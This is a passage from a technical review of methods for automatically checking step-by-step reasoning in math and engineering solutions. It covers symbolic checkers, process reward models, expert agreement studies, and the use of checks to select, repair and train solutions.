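The counts come from a single small model, so the proportions may differ for others. The team also tested stronger models on 32 questions for which every correct answer from the small model had relied on unsound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These models date from 2025, and the choice of questions probably makes the rates higher than usual.

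### Training a model on errors that pass

Zi and colleagues propose a way to catch steps that use the wrong formula or variable. A symbolic checker first rejects steps with incorrect calculations or units. A process reward model then scores the remaining steps by how well they fit the problem. The team trained this model on wrong steps that pass the symbolic checker, since those are the ones it has to recognise.

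Applied to step 3 of the water problem, their method works as follows.

1. Start from a correct step, here 150 / (5.0 × 4.18) = 7.18 K.
2. Have GPT-5.2 propose a swap. It replaces either the formula with another one from the same field or an input with a variable that has the same unit, such as the hot stream's 2.0 kg/s for the total flow.
3. Let a program recalculate the result, which is now 17.94 K. GPT-5.2 does no arithmetic, so it can't introduce a calculation error.
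4. Add the new step to the training data as a wrong step.

The paper illustrates a formula swap with a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The problem is to find its kinetic energy, which is 9 J, but the swapped step calculates its momentum, 6 kg m/s. The step passes the symbolic checker because the momentum is correct. A simpler check of dimensions would catch this error, since momentum and energy have different dimensions. Swaps between two variables with the same unit are harder to detect.

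The team generated 140,000 wrong steps and collected the same number of correct ones, based on competition mathematics problems from a dataset called PRM800K. GPT-5.2 also decided which of the original steps were correct, so some of its mistakes may have entered the training data. The process reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1. For each pair of a correct and a wrong step, training tries to reduce the loss

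max(0, 0.5 − (score of correct step − score of wrong step)).

If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, they differ by more than 0.5, so the loss is zero. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes them further apart.

The table compares the results with the best earlier process reward model on each test. The ProcessBench column uses the score introduced in the first section. The PRMBench column shows the average of the soundness scores from PRMBench, another benchmark for process reward models. The last column gives the share of mathematics problems solved when each system used its scores to choose among eight candidates.

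| System | ProcessBench | PRMBench soundness | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 68.8 | 69.0 | 47.8% |
| Trained model with symbolic checker | 74.2 | 73.0 | 51.5% |
| Best earlier model in the comparison | 73.5 | 71.2 | 49.4% |

The complete system is only slightly better than the best earlier models, and it depends heavily on the symbolic checker. Without the checker, the trained model chose among the eight answers no better than a majority vote, which solved 48.1% of the problems.

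The two kinds of swap seem to complement each other. Training on formula swaps alone gave a score of 71.2 on ProcessBench, variable swaps alone gave 70.9, and an equal mixture gave 75.4. In a separate comparison on MATH problems, the symbolic checker added 4.3 points, an ordinary process reward model added 3.4, and training on the swaps added another 3.8. The paper's figures are not fully consistent, so small differences deserve caution. For example, the mixture's score of 75.4 is higher than the 74.2 reported for the complete system in the main results.

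ProcessBench contains errors that models made on their own, so training on artificial swaps seems to help with real errors in mathematics. The evidence for physics and chemistry is weaker. The team trained the model further on 1,000 correct and 1,000 swapped steps from SciBench, a set of college science problems. Adding the symbolic checker then improved results on science questions by an average of 3.6 points. But the science benchmarks grade final answers, so they don't show whether the model can spot a wrong variable in a physics derivation.

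Each swap changes a single written step, so missing assumptions, skipped steps and pairs of errors that cancel out are untested and absent from the training data. Zi and colleagues note that their format may not handle the implicit assumptions of real engineering questions well.

A misstated rule like the fifth planted error can't occur in a solution that the model writes in the typed format. The solver names an operation and the checker executes it, so the stated rule always matches the calculation. The check can still miss this error in existing text, because a translator may silently correct the rule when converting the text to the typed format.

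As an alternative to swaps, the paper suggests sampling thousands of solutions and looking for wrong steps in those that pass the checker but reach a wrong answer. These errors would be more natural, but the method would miss every error in solutions that reach a correct answer. Someone would also have to separate the wrong steps from the many correct ones in each solution.

### Correct steps that fail

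A check strict enough to catch small errors may also reject correct work. The checker of Zi and colleagues has a tolerance of one part in 100,000, so it would accept 150 / 20.9 = 7.1770 but reject the correctly rounded 7.18, which is off by 41 parts in 100,000. This tolerance suits a typed format in which the solver can give many digits, but not ordinary written solutions.

Allowances for rounding can remove most of these false alarms. Gull and colleagues examined 3,077 arithmetic flags on correct answers and found that only 12 arose because the solver had carried more digits than it displayed. The remaining false alarms in EngTrace therefore probably have other causes, such as misread notation.

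Notation also causes errors in grading final answers. Experts reviewed a sample of answers that EngTrace had marked incorrect, and in 8 of 86 readings they judged the answer correct. In four of these, the program had compared the reference value with the last number in a list, which was only an index. In the other four, the program had misread a label, for example because the solver had answered "yes" instead of naming the property.

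A valid alternative route can look like a missing step. Experts reviewed cases where EngTrace's judge had ruled that a solution failed to reach a milestone, and in 33 of 96 readings they found that the solver's route didn't need that milestone.

If a program doesn't support the mathematics in a step, its verdict should be "not checked", but some systems treat the step as a failure. The equation test of Zhao and colleagues rejects a match if it can't complete enough trials. Zi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the process reward model assess such steps alone. They also trained the model on ordinary calculation and syntax errors, because the symbolic checker hasn't removed them from these steps. In geometry, where the checker often abstained, the system was 71.5% accurate, compared with 68.3% for a standard process reward model. Its advantage was larger in algebra and calculus, where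 the checker rarely abstained (89.6% compared with 85.1%).

Learned checks also raise false alarms, especially on difficult problems. On ProcessBench, Zi and colleagues' complete system wrongly reported an error in 5.5% of error-free solutions to grade-school problems and 17.5% of error-free solutions to problems in the hardest set.

Telling a model to look for faults may make it reject more problems but solve fewer valid ones. Yang and Wang retested four models with the option to call a problem "flawed" and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, and three of the four solved fewer of the valid ones.

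### When errors are rare

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than real ones if most steps are correct. Suppose a check flags 60% of wrong steps and 2% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 steps.

| Wrong steps | Real errors flagged | Correct steps flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,200 | 160 | 88% |
| 500 (5%) | 300 | 190 | 61% |
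| 100 (1%) | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 6 | 200 | 3% |

The check is equally good in every row, but its precision falls from 88% to 3%. In general,

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p)),

where p is the share of steps that are wrong, r is the recall and f is the share of correct steps that the check flags. With errors in 1% of steps and a recall of 60%, a precision of 90% requires f to be no more than about 0.07%, or seven false alarms in 10,000 correct steps.

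EngTrace shows the same tendency. Wrong steps are rarer in solutions with correct answers, and all three checks had lower precision on those solutions.

| Check | Precision, all solutions | Precision, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic check | 0.872 | 0.817 |
| Judged step check | 0.640 | 0.467 |
| Best process reward model | 0.539 | 0.246 |

The judge's figure for correct answers is based on only 15 flags, seven of which marked real errors. The kinds of error also differ between the two groups, so base rates may not explain the whole drop. The arithmetic check's figure drops the least, as expected for a check with few false alarms.

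In the planted-error test, GPT-5 flagged none of the 120 original steps, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Suppose one step in 200 contains a misstated rule and the judge catches a third of them. In 10,000 steps, it would find about 17 of the 50 misstated rules. If it raised no false alarms, every flag would be correct, but at a rate of 2.5% it would also raise about 249 false alarms, and only 6% of its flags would be correct. Telling these cases apart requires a much larger sample of correct steps.

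False alarms also add up within a solution. If a check flags 2% of correct steps and these false alarms are independent, rejecting every solution with a flag would discard about 18% of faultless ten-step solutions.

One remedy is to require a second check to confirm each flag. In the row with 100 wrong steps, an independent check with the same error rates would confirm 36 of the 60 real errors and about 4 of the 198 false alarms. Precision would rise from 23% to 90%, but the share of errors found would fall from 60% to 36%.

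In practice, two checks are rarely independent. If both use the same parser, a missing bracket can cause the same error in both, and the second check will confirm the first one's false alarm. The second check should therefore use the original text instead of the parsed record.

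## How automated checks compare with human graders

An automated check's precision and recall depend on which steps human graders marked as wrong. Graders sometimes disagree, so a fair comparison begins by measuring how well they agree.

### Running a fair comparison

Suppose a team wants to know how well its step checker agrees with engineers. It can proceed as follows.

1. Draw solutions at random within each subject, difficulty level and model, and include enough solutions with wrong steps. If nearly every step is right, a checker that never flags anything looks accurate.
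2. Hide the model's name and the checker's verdicts. Graders who see a score tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.
3. Have at least three qualified people label every step. They need a label for correct steps that take an unusual route, and one for lines that make no claim.
4. Measure their agreement before they discuss anything, and only then let them settle the steps on which they differ.
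5. Give each grader a few solutions twice, the second time near the end, to find out how consistent they are and whether they get careless as they tire.
6. Use some of the solutions to set the checker's tolerances and prompts, and the others to measure its accuracy. Solutions to the same problem belong in the same group, or the settings may already fit the test.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who each call 94 of 100 steps correct will agree on most steps even if they pick them at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

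κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label.

The table shows two pairs of graders who each labelled 100 steps. In each pair, the graders disagreed on eight steps, and each grader flagged four that the other did not.

| | Both say correct | Both say wrong | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
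|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | 90 | 2 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Errors are common | 46 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the first row, each grader calls 94% of the steps correct and 6% wrong. Chance agreement is therefore 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. In the second row, chance agreement is 0.5, so the same 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84.

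Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of steps the graders call wrong. In the first row, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, which gives an AC1 of 0.91.

Kappa and AC1 are both valid, but they can give very different impressions. The graders in the first row agreed on only two of the ten steps that at least one of them flagged. That is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable list of errors, and the low kappa reflects it better than the high AC1. Readers who only want to know whether most steps are fine can rely on AC1. A report should also include the counts so that readers can judge for themselves.

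Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders. It averages the agreement over all pairs of graders and calculates chance agreement from how often the whole group uses each label. Three experts reviewed 30 electrical engineering templates to certify them for EngTrace, and only five of their 90 decisions were rejections. All three agreed on 27 templates (90%), but Fleiss' kappa was low, at 0.365, while AC1 was 0.926. The civil and industrial engineering experts approved every template, so kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

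### The EngTrace expert study

Gull and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison discussed here. They chose 15 templates, one for each combination of engineering branch and difficulty level, and drew four problems from each. Five models that the benchmark does not rank each attempted all 60 problems: Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Fifteen experts, three per branch, labelled the 300 solutions, with each expert reading the 60 from their branch.

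The selection favoured answers that are hard to grade, such as formulas, vectors and answers with several parts. Only three of the 15 selected templates have a single number as the answer, compared with 89 of the full set of 150.

The experts labelled every step and milestone, the final answer, and the overall soundness of the reasoning. They then wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 times they had labelled a step incorrect. They also relabelled seven solutions each and settled the 255 steps on which they had disagreed, both times without knowing the earlier labels.

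Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.966 for final answers, 0.880 for milestones and 0.781 for steps. They agreed least on the step labels, which a step checker needs. Even a single expert's labels sometimes changed between the first and second readings of the same solutions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.828.

Graders' overall judgements of soundness were of little use for testing checkers, because they depended almost entirely on the final answer. For a randomly chosen pair of one sound and one unsound solution, the correctness of the answer ranks the two in the right order about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A program that looked only at the answer would therefore seem to be an excellent judge of reasoning, which is a good reason to ask graders to label individual steps.

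The next table compares the program with the experts on milestones and wrong steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| What the program looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones, by matching numbers | 0.927 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| Milestones, with a language-model judge for the rest | 0.930 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| Wrong steps, by the arithmetic check | 0.872 | 0.317 | 0.465 |
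| Wrong steps, by the arithmetic check and the judged step check | 0.707 | 0.603 | 0.651 |

The program is much better at finding the right intermediate quantities than at finding wrong steps. The judge mainly helps with milestones that appear in an unexpected form, so it raises recall but hardly changes precision. The two milestone scores come from separate runs. In the run with the judge, matching alone reached 0.921, and the judge added 0.037.

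The program and the experts gave the same verdict on the final answer (correct, partly correct or incorrect) for 93.0% of the solutions. Excluding the 19 solutions that the experts called partly correct, they agreed on 98.6%. The program agreed with the experts on every answer that was a single number or a formula, but on only 80% of answers with several parts. Most of those disagreements came from one template, where the program relied on a reference answer that listed only the last of the results the question asked for, while the experts graded against the question itself.

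The paper uses kappa for the experts and mostly F1 for the program, so these figures don't show whether the program agrees with an expert as well as another expert would. A direct test would treat each expert in turn as the checker and score their labels against those of the other two.

### Judges and process reward models on the same steps

Gull and colleagues also tested three process reward models on the experts' step labels, flagging any step that scored below 0.5 as wrong. The best model ranked steps quite well, scoring a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one about 82.5% of the time. But in solutions with correct answers, about three in four of the steps it flagged were actually correct, partly because wrong steps are rare in those solutions.

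The team tried other thresholds, choosing them on one half of the solutions and testing them on the other, but none reached a precision of 0.80 in solutions with correct answers.

The judged step check was more precise on those solutions, but it had the advantage of a prompt that contains the reference steps. Process reward models normally receive only the problem and the solution.

Judges can be lenient. In the alternative design mentioned earlier, which consults a panel of judges about some of the steps, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the wrong steps it was given, excluding those in solutions by Llama 3.1 70B.

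The judges were lenient with almost every model and did not favour those from their own company. Removing the judge from the same family as the solver changed the score by at most 0.006, and replacing the whole panel with judges from other companies made no real difference either.

### Results on new solutions

Gull and colleagues call most of these figures in-sample because they used the same 300 solutions to choose the checker's settings and to measure its accuracy. A setting may suit these solutions by luck and do worse on others. The team avoided this problem for only one setting, the tolerance for final answers. They fitted it on one half of the solutions and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Agreement was 91.5% in one half and 93.9% in the other, close to the overall 93.0%.

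A better test used solutions by the models that the benchmark ranks, none of which the team had used to design the checker. Two experts read each of 144 verdicts on final answers and 97 of the judge's rulings on milestones, without knowing which model had written the solution.

| Verdict | Readings | Confirmed by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 166 | 160 (96%) |
| Final answer incorrect | 86 | 75 (87%) |
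| Milestone reached, according to the judge | 98 | 83 (85%) |
| Milestone missing, according to the judge | 96 | 75 (78%) |

The two experts agreed with each other on 97% of the answers and 88% of the milestones. When the program accepts an answer, it is about as reliable as a second expert, but its rejections should be rechecked. The milestone rulings look worse than those in the first study, where precision was 0.930, partly because this sample contains only the difficult cases that number matching had left to the judge.

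Averaging these rows would not give a realistic overall accuracy, because the team deliberately included a much higher share of rejected and partly correct answers than occurs in practice.

### Kendall's tau and the PRISM-Physics study

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict on each step. Kendall's tau measures how closely two graders agree on the order of solutions. Suppose a teacher gives three solutions 9, 6 and 3 points, and a program gives them 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Tau is 1 if every pair agrees and −1 if every pair is reversed.

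Scores are often tied, so studies generally use a version called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √(P₁ P₂).

C is the number of pairs that the two graders put in the same order, and D is the number they put in reverse order. P₁ is the number of pairs in which the first grader gives the two items different scores, and P₂ is the corresponding number for the second grader.

Zhao and colleagues used tau-b to test the scoring rule of PRISM-Physics. The test covered DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems, ten from each of seven areas of physics. Two people graded each solution independently, and if their scores were far apart, a third person decided the score.

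| Method | Tau-b with human scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics rule | 0.346 | 0.0001 |
| Language-model judge | 0.294 | 0.007 |
| PSAS-S, an earlier step scorer | 0.213 | 0.022 |

All three methods agree with human graders more than chance would explain, but none agrees closely. If there were no ties, a value of 0.346, about the same as in the example with three solutions, would mean that the program and the graders put 67% of all pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

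The study is too small to show which method is best. The p-values test whether each coefficient differs from zero, not whether the coefficients differ from each other. The standard error implied by the p-values is roughly 0.1 for each coefficient, and the rule's coefficient is only 0.05 higher than the judge's. Some of the random variation cancels out in a comparison because all three methods scored the same solutions. A suitable test would resample the 70 solutions thousands of times, recompute all the coefficients and count how often the ranking of the methods changes. Halving the standard error would require about 280 solutions.

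The judge was also at a disadvantage because it could only give 0 or 1. If it had accepted 16 of the 70 solutions and the human graders had given every solution a different score, its tau-b could not have exceeded 0.60, even if it had picked exactly the 16 best. The rule could award partial credit, so it did not have this limit. A fairer comparison would use a judge that also awards partial credit.

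The choice of graders and solutions also limits the study. The paper's description of its annotators largely matches its student authors, many of whom had won medals in physics olympiads. The annotators clearly knew the physics, but they may not have been independent of the method. All the solutions came from one model. Without a figure for how well the first two graders agreed, there is no way to tell how high the coefficient could have been. A tau-b of 0.35 is poor if two people reach 0.8 with each other, but quite good if they reach only 0.4.

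### Scoring with a rubric

Examiners often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) uses one for calculations about the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight criteria, and their weighted sum gives a score out of 100. A solution to the water problem that used the plain average in the mixer would still get 80 if the judge took off points only for the formula.

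To calibrate the judge, one expert scored 62 solutions with the same rubric. The table shows the agreement between the judge and the expert as a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a difference of two points counts more than a difference of one. The last column shows how much higher or lower the judge scored than the expert on average.

| Criterion | Weight | Weighted kappa | Judge minus expert |
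|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of formula | 20% | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Use of the given values | 15% | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Consistent units | 15% | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Correct calculation | 15% | 0.71 | +0.08 |
| Physically plausible values | 10% | 0.68 | +0.11 |
| Stated and justified assumptions | 5% | 0.72 | +0.06 |
| Interpretation of the result | 10% | 0.74 | +0.09 |
| Clear presentation | 10% | 0.76 | +0.04 |

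The judge agreed with the expert least on physical plausibility and correct calculation, and it gave too much credit on both. Scoring of calculations is easy to improve because a program can recompute the arithmetic, but scoring of plausibility is harder to improve. With only one expert for comparison, the 0.68 agreement on plausibility may mean that the judge is weak or that two experts would also disagree.

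If the offsets are in rubric points, they raise a solution's total by about 1.6 out of 100 on average. Zheng and colleagues allow for an error of three to five points in a model's score, so small gaps between models mean little. The judge and the expert ranked six models almost identically. Their rank correlation was 0.94, which for six models with no ties is the value when just two adjacent models swap places. However, agreeing on a ranking is easier than agreeing on individual solutions, because errors on individual solutions tend to average out.

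*HARDMATH* (Fan, Martinson and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt at rubric grading in applied mathematics. Its problems require approximations, and GPT-4o graded solutions to most of them using rubrics adapted from a university course. For one kind of integral, a solution earned half the credit if it found the point that dominates the integral and tried to expand the function around it, even if the final answer was wrong.

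People then reviewed some of the grades and corrected them. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt and three types of problem, the average correction ranged from −0.15 to +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 15 of the 36 cases it was zero. These averages can understate disagreement, because if a reviewer adds half a point to one solution and subtracts half a point from another, the average correction is zero. Several of the models also solved almost none of the problems, and a solution with nothing right in it is easy to grade.

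### What happens when graders see the score first

The reviewers in the study by Fan and colleagues were correcting existing grades, which could have anchored their judgments to those grades. The same problem affects the human study of EngJudge, a system that grades engineering solutions in eight stages. Wasiq and colleagues showed nine engineering students the problem, the solution and EngJudge's scores, and asked them to rate those scores. The correlation between the students and EngJudge was 0.975, with an average difference of 0.67 points out of 10.

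In the study by Zheng and colleagues, where the expert scored independently, the rank correlations for single criteria were only 0.71 to 0.86. The design of the EngJudge study probably explains much of the difference. Each student looked at four questions, and it is easier to accept a score of 6 than to work out an independent one. The students found the scores acceptable, but they might have given different ones themselves.

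Independent human scores would have been especially useful here, because the scoring method can greatly change a judge's scores. When a Gemini judge scored all eight stages in a single call, solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 out of 10. With EngJudge's separate prompts, penalties and deductions for earlier errors, the average was 2.9. With a gap this wide, even a small group of engineers, grading without seeing either score, could have shown which was closer to their own standards.

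### Where people and programs disagree

In the EngTrace study's readings of new solutions, the program gave too little credit more often than too much. The expert disagreed with the program in 44 of 288 readings of final answers. The program had given too little credit in 28 of these and too much in 12, and the other four were mostly matters of opinion. This sample was not representative either, but the pattern is consistent with a program that has only one reference answer and a fixed set of ways to write it.

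Partial credit causes many of the disagreements. Experts rejected nine of the program's 36 "partly correct" judgments. In four of the nine, the program had given credit for a correct number attached to the wrong quantity, an error a person would see at once. This is like giving half marks to an answer that swaps the speed and the temperature in the water problem.

People also recognize when two formulas mean the same thing in context. Zhao and colleagues found that their program missed equivalent integrals written with a different choice of variable, and it can't grade answers written in words. A teacher may give credit for reasoning that a student left out but must have used. That can be fair, but it can also reward a lucky guess, so the rubric should state when to give such credit.

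Sometimes the question itself is flawed. One problem in PRISM-Physics is to find the largest n for which a particle can have a stable circular orbit under an attractive force proportional to 1/rⁿ. The reference answer is n < 3. A model derived this inequality correctly but then answered n = 3, and a language model classified the error as an unjustified assumption. But orbits are stable for every n below 3 and not for 3 itself, so no largest value exists. A physicist might notice this and mark the model down only slightly, while a program can only compare the answer with the reference.

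People are also better at explaining what went wrong. When three experts sorted 137 wrong answers from EngTrace by the most basic error in each, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.912, even higher than for single milestones. The experts already knew each answer was wrong and could look for the cause, which is easier than checking a correct-looking solution for mistakes.

Programs are better than people at long, repetitive checking. A program recomputes a line such as 150 / 20.9 even when the final answer is right, and it applies the same rounding rule to every solution. Human graders sometimes skip such lines, so some flags counted as false alarms in the expert study may have been real errors that the experts missed. Showing graders the disputed calculation by itself, after they have finished their own labels, helps identify these errors.

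Experts also make small mistakes in their own work. During the certification of the EngTrace templates, two hand calculations in one round gave the right value in pascals when the reference answer was in kilopascals. A unit check would resolve such a mismatch.

### Cost

Expert labels take a lot of time. In the EngTrace study, three people labelled each of the 300 solutions, which made 900 readings. If each reading took ten minutes, the total would be 150 hours, not counting the written reasons or the second round of labels.

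The arithmetic check and milestone matching cost almost nothing to run, though someone has to write and test them. Language-model judges cost more than these checks but less than human graders. EngJudge makes 11 calls to a language model for every solution, so grading one model on all 696 of its problems takes 7,656 calls. EngTrace usually needs at most two calls per solution, one for milestones that the program could not find and one for the steps.

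More calls do not guarantee a better grade, and neither system's designers have published the cost of a correct verdict. A team can estimate it from its own sample by dividing the total cost of a check, including the time people spend on false alarms, by the number of real errors it finds. A judge with a low price per call can still have a high cost per real error, since an engineer may need several minutes to dismiss each false alarm.

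### Dividing the work

Programs should recompute the arithmetic, convert the units, test the balances and look for milestones, because these tasks have fixed rules and people do them slowly and inconsistently. A judge can then read what the rules can't parse, such as a milestone in an unusual form. When a solution's answer is correct, a judge misses most of the errors in its steps, so it is less suitable as their only reader.

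People should approve the reference solutions, balances and limits that the programs use, because a mistake in any of these affects every solution. They should also decide whether a law applies to the situation, whether an unstated assumption is acceptable, and how much credit an unusual method deserves.

When there are too many solutions for people to read them all, it makes sense to have them read three groups: solutions on which the checks disagree, rejected solutions that matter to the result, and a random sample of those that passed every check. Without the random sample, nobody learns what the checks miss. If a person reads 100 solutions from this sample and finds no errors, up to about 3% of all passing solutions may still contain one, at 95% confidence. With 300 solutions, the limit falls to 1%. These limits assume that the reader notices every error, so a second person should read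 part of the sample independently.

Sampling doesn't help with a single design calculation that someone will build from. An engineer should read the whole solution, preferably before seeing the program's results, and then review every flagged step.

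## Using the checks to select, repair and train solutions

A check's verdict can help produce better solutions as well as grade finished ones. A program can use it to choose among many attempts, tell a model what to fix, or reward the model during training. A check that is good enough for one of these uses may be too weak for another.

### How good the check has to be

Suppose a model solves a problem 50 times and five of the solutions are right. A check flags 80% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones, so about nine wrong and 4.5 right solutions pass. A random pick from these is right a third of the time. If the check never flagged a right solution, the pick would be right 36% of the time, but if it instead flagged 95% of the wrong ones, the pick would be right 67% of the time. Selection therefore depends mainly on recall, the share of wrong solutions the check flags, as long as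 several solutions are right. If only one is right, a false alarm can leave no right solution to pick.

Repair also needs precision, because a false alarm prompts the model to change a correct step. Recall still matters, since the process stops as soon as a solution passes, and every further attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to pass. If wrong solutions pass 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five wrong attempts passes is 41%.

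Training is the most demanding use of the checks. Random mistakes by a check partly cancel out over thousands of solutions, but systematic ones do not, because training rewards the same pattern each time it occurs. The precision and recall measured before training may also stop applying, because the trained model writes different solutions.

### Selecting among 50 solutions

Gao and colleagues used their SymPy verifier to choose one of 50 solutions that a model wrote for each problem in TPBench, the theoretical physics benchmark.

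1. Turn each final formula into code and evaluate it for five sets of inputs. If several solutions give identical outputs, keep only one of them.
2. Have the verifier go through each remaining solution step by step and judge it right or wrong. Repeat this ten times and average the verdicts.
3. If several solutions score within 0.05 of the best, have a language model compare them in pairs, and choose the one that wins most often.

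The team compared this with a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, and with a simpler judge that reads the whole solution ten times without running code. In every case the same model wrote and judged the solutions. The table shows the number of problems solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Solver and level | Problems | Majority vote | Judge of whole solutions | Step verifier with SymPy | At least one of 50 right |
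|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The best-known result is for Gemini 2.5 Pro on level 5, the hardest level, where the verifier solved 54.5% of the problems and the majority vote solved 36.4%, a difference of two problems. On level 4, the majority vote solved one more problem than the verifier.

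Across the seven rows, a correct solution was available for 60 problems, of which the verifier solved 48 and the majority vote 42. This favours the verifier, but the rows reuse the same problems, so they are not seven independent tests. On 20 hard AIME problems, both methods solved the same number when used with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the verifier solved five and the majority vote three.

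The verifier also loses useful information when Step 1 removes duplicates, because a formula that the model reached 30 times then counts no more than one it reached once. Breaking ties by the number of duplicates might work better than the pairwise comparisons, which Gao and colleagues found to be close to random when used after the simpler judge.

### Did SymPy make the difference?

Unlike the simpler judge, the step verifier examines each step separately and runs SymPy scripts for most steps. On level 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three problems with the simpler judge and six with the step verifier, but either difference could have caused the improvement. Gao and colleagues credit both. Running the step verifier with the same instructions but without SymPy would separate their effects.

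No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. The closest substitute is the best-of-eight test by Zi and colleagues on mathematics problems, where the symbolic checker added 3.7 percentage points. This suggests that the rules themselves provide a real but modest gain.

Later systems for research physics still review single steps. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a separate language model receives only one recorded step and the full text of the steps it depends on. It recalculates quantities with its own tools, then accepts or rejects the step and gives a justification. Withholding the rest of the solution makes this reviewer less likely to repeat the solver's reasoning, which was a risk when Gemini judged its own work on TPBench. Another reviewer works backwards from the answer to the problem statement, looking for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions.

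### Conditions that two equivalent theories must meet

The most careful test of repair comes from quantum field theory. Physicists sometimes propose that two theories with different particles and forces behave identically at low energies, and Seiberg duality is a well-known class of such proposals. The original evidence for it came from quantities that have to agree if the theories really are equivalent. Yu (2026), in *DUALITY CERT*, describes a program that calculates several of these exactly. It tests four groups of conditions:

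- Anomalies are sums over the charges of a theory's particles. Some must be zero for a theory to make sense, and others must be the same in both theories.
- Every term in the superpotential, the formula that describes the interactions, must have a total R-charge of exactly 2. The R-charge is a kind of charge that particles have in these theories.
- The central charge, which roughly measures how many independent ways a theory has to vary, must be the same in both.
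- The simplest combinations of fields must match, up to a fixed length.

One of the anomalies is the sum of the cubes of the R-charges of all fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. Take a pair from one of the families in Yu's benchmark. The first theory has 24 fermions with charge 1 and 81 with charge −1/3. The second has 51 with charge 1, 108 with charge −2/3 and 54 with charge 1/3. The sums are

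24 − 81/27 = 21,

51 − 108 × 8/27 + 54/27 = 21.

If someone changes the charge of nine of those 54 fermions from 1/3 to 0, the second sum falls to 20.67 and the pair fails.

The program issues a certificate if at least one check passes and none fails. For a typical valid pair, 11 of the program's 23 checks pass and the other 12 give no verdict, because they are switched off, unfinished or lack the data they need. Two theories can also pass all 11 checks without being equivalent, just as the plain average in the mixer satisfies the mass balance. The certificate therefore means only that the program found no inconsistency in what it tested. Equivalent theories can also fail a check. One check compares combinations of fields by counting the fields in each, but a single field in one theory can correspond to two in the other.

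### Repairing 145 broken claims

Yu started from pairs of theories that had a certificate and made one change to the second theory in each. The change altered a charge in 52 cases, altered the size of a symmetry group in 42, deleted an interaction term in 38, and changed the sign of an interaction term in 13. A model then received both theories and had to return a corrected version of the second. Yu preregistered the study, fixing the analysis before the main experiment began so that nobody could choose the most favorable comparison afterwards.

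The table shows the share of claims that each model repaired, averaged over three runs. MiniMax-M2.5 was part of a separately preregistered extension.

| Method | Attempts | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 8.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Retry, told only that the theory failed | Up to 5 | 16.6% | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Retry, told how many checks failed but not which | Up to 5 | 14.7% | 16.3% | 26.7% |
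| Retry, told which checks failed | Up to 5 | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Independent attempts until one passes | Up to 11 | 41.8% | 17.0% | 54.0% |

Retrying after a message that said only "failed" improved all three models' results by 7 to 12 percentage points, though some of this gain comes from having more attempts. Naming the failed checks raised Qwen-Plus's result by another 8.7 points but made no detectable difference for the other two models. Qwen-Plus also did 6.4 points better with the names than with a message that hid them, so it apparently used their meaning.

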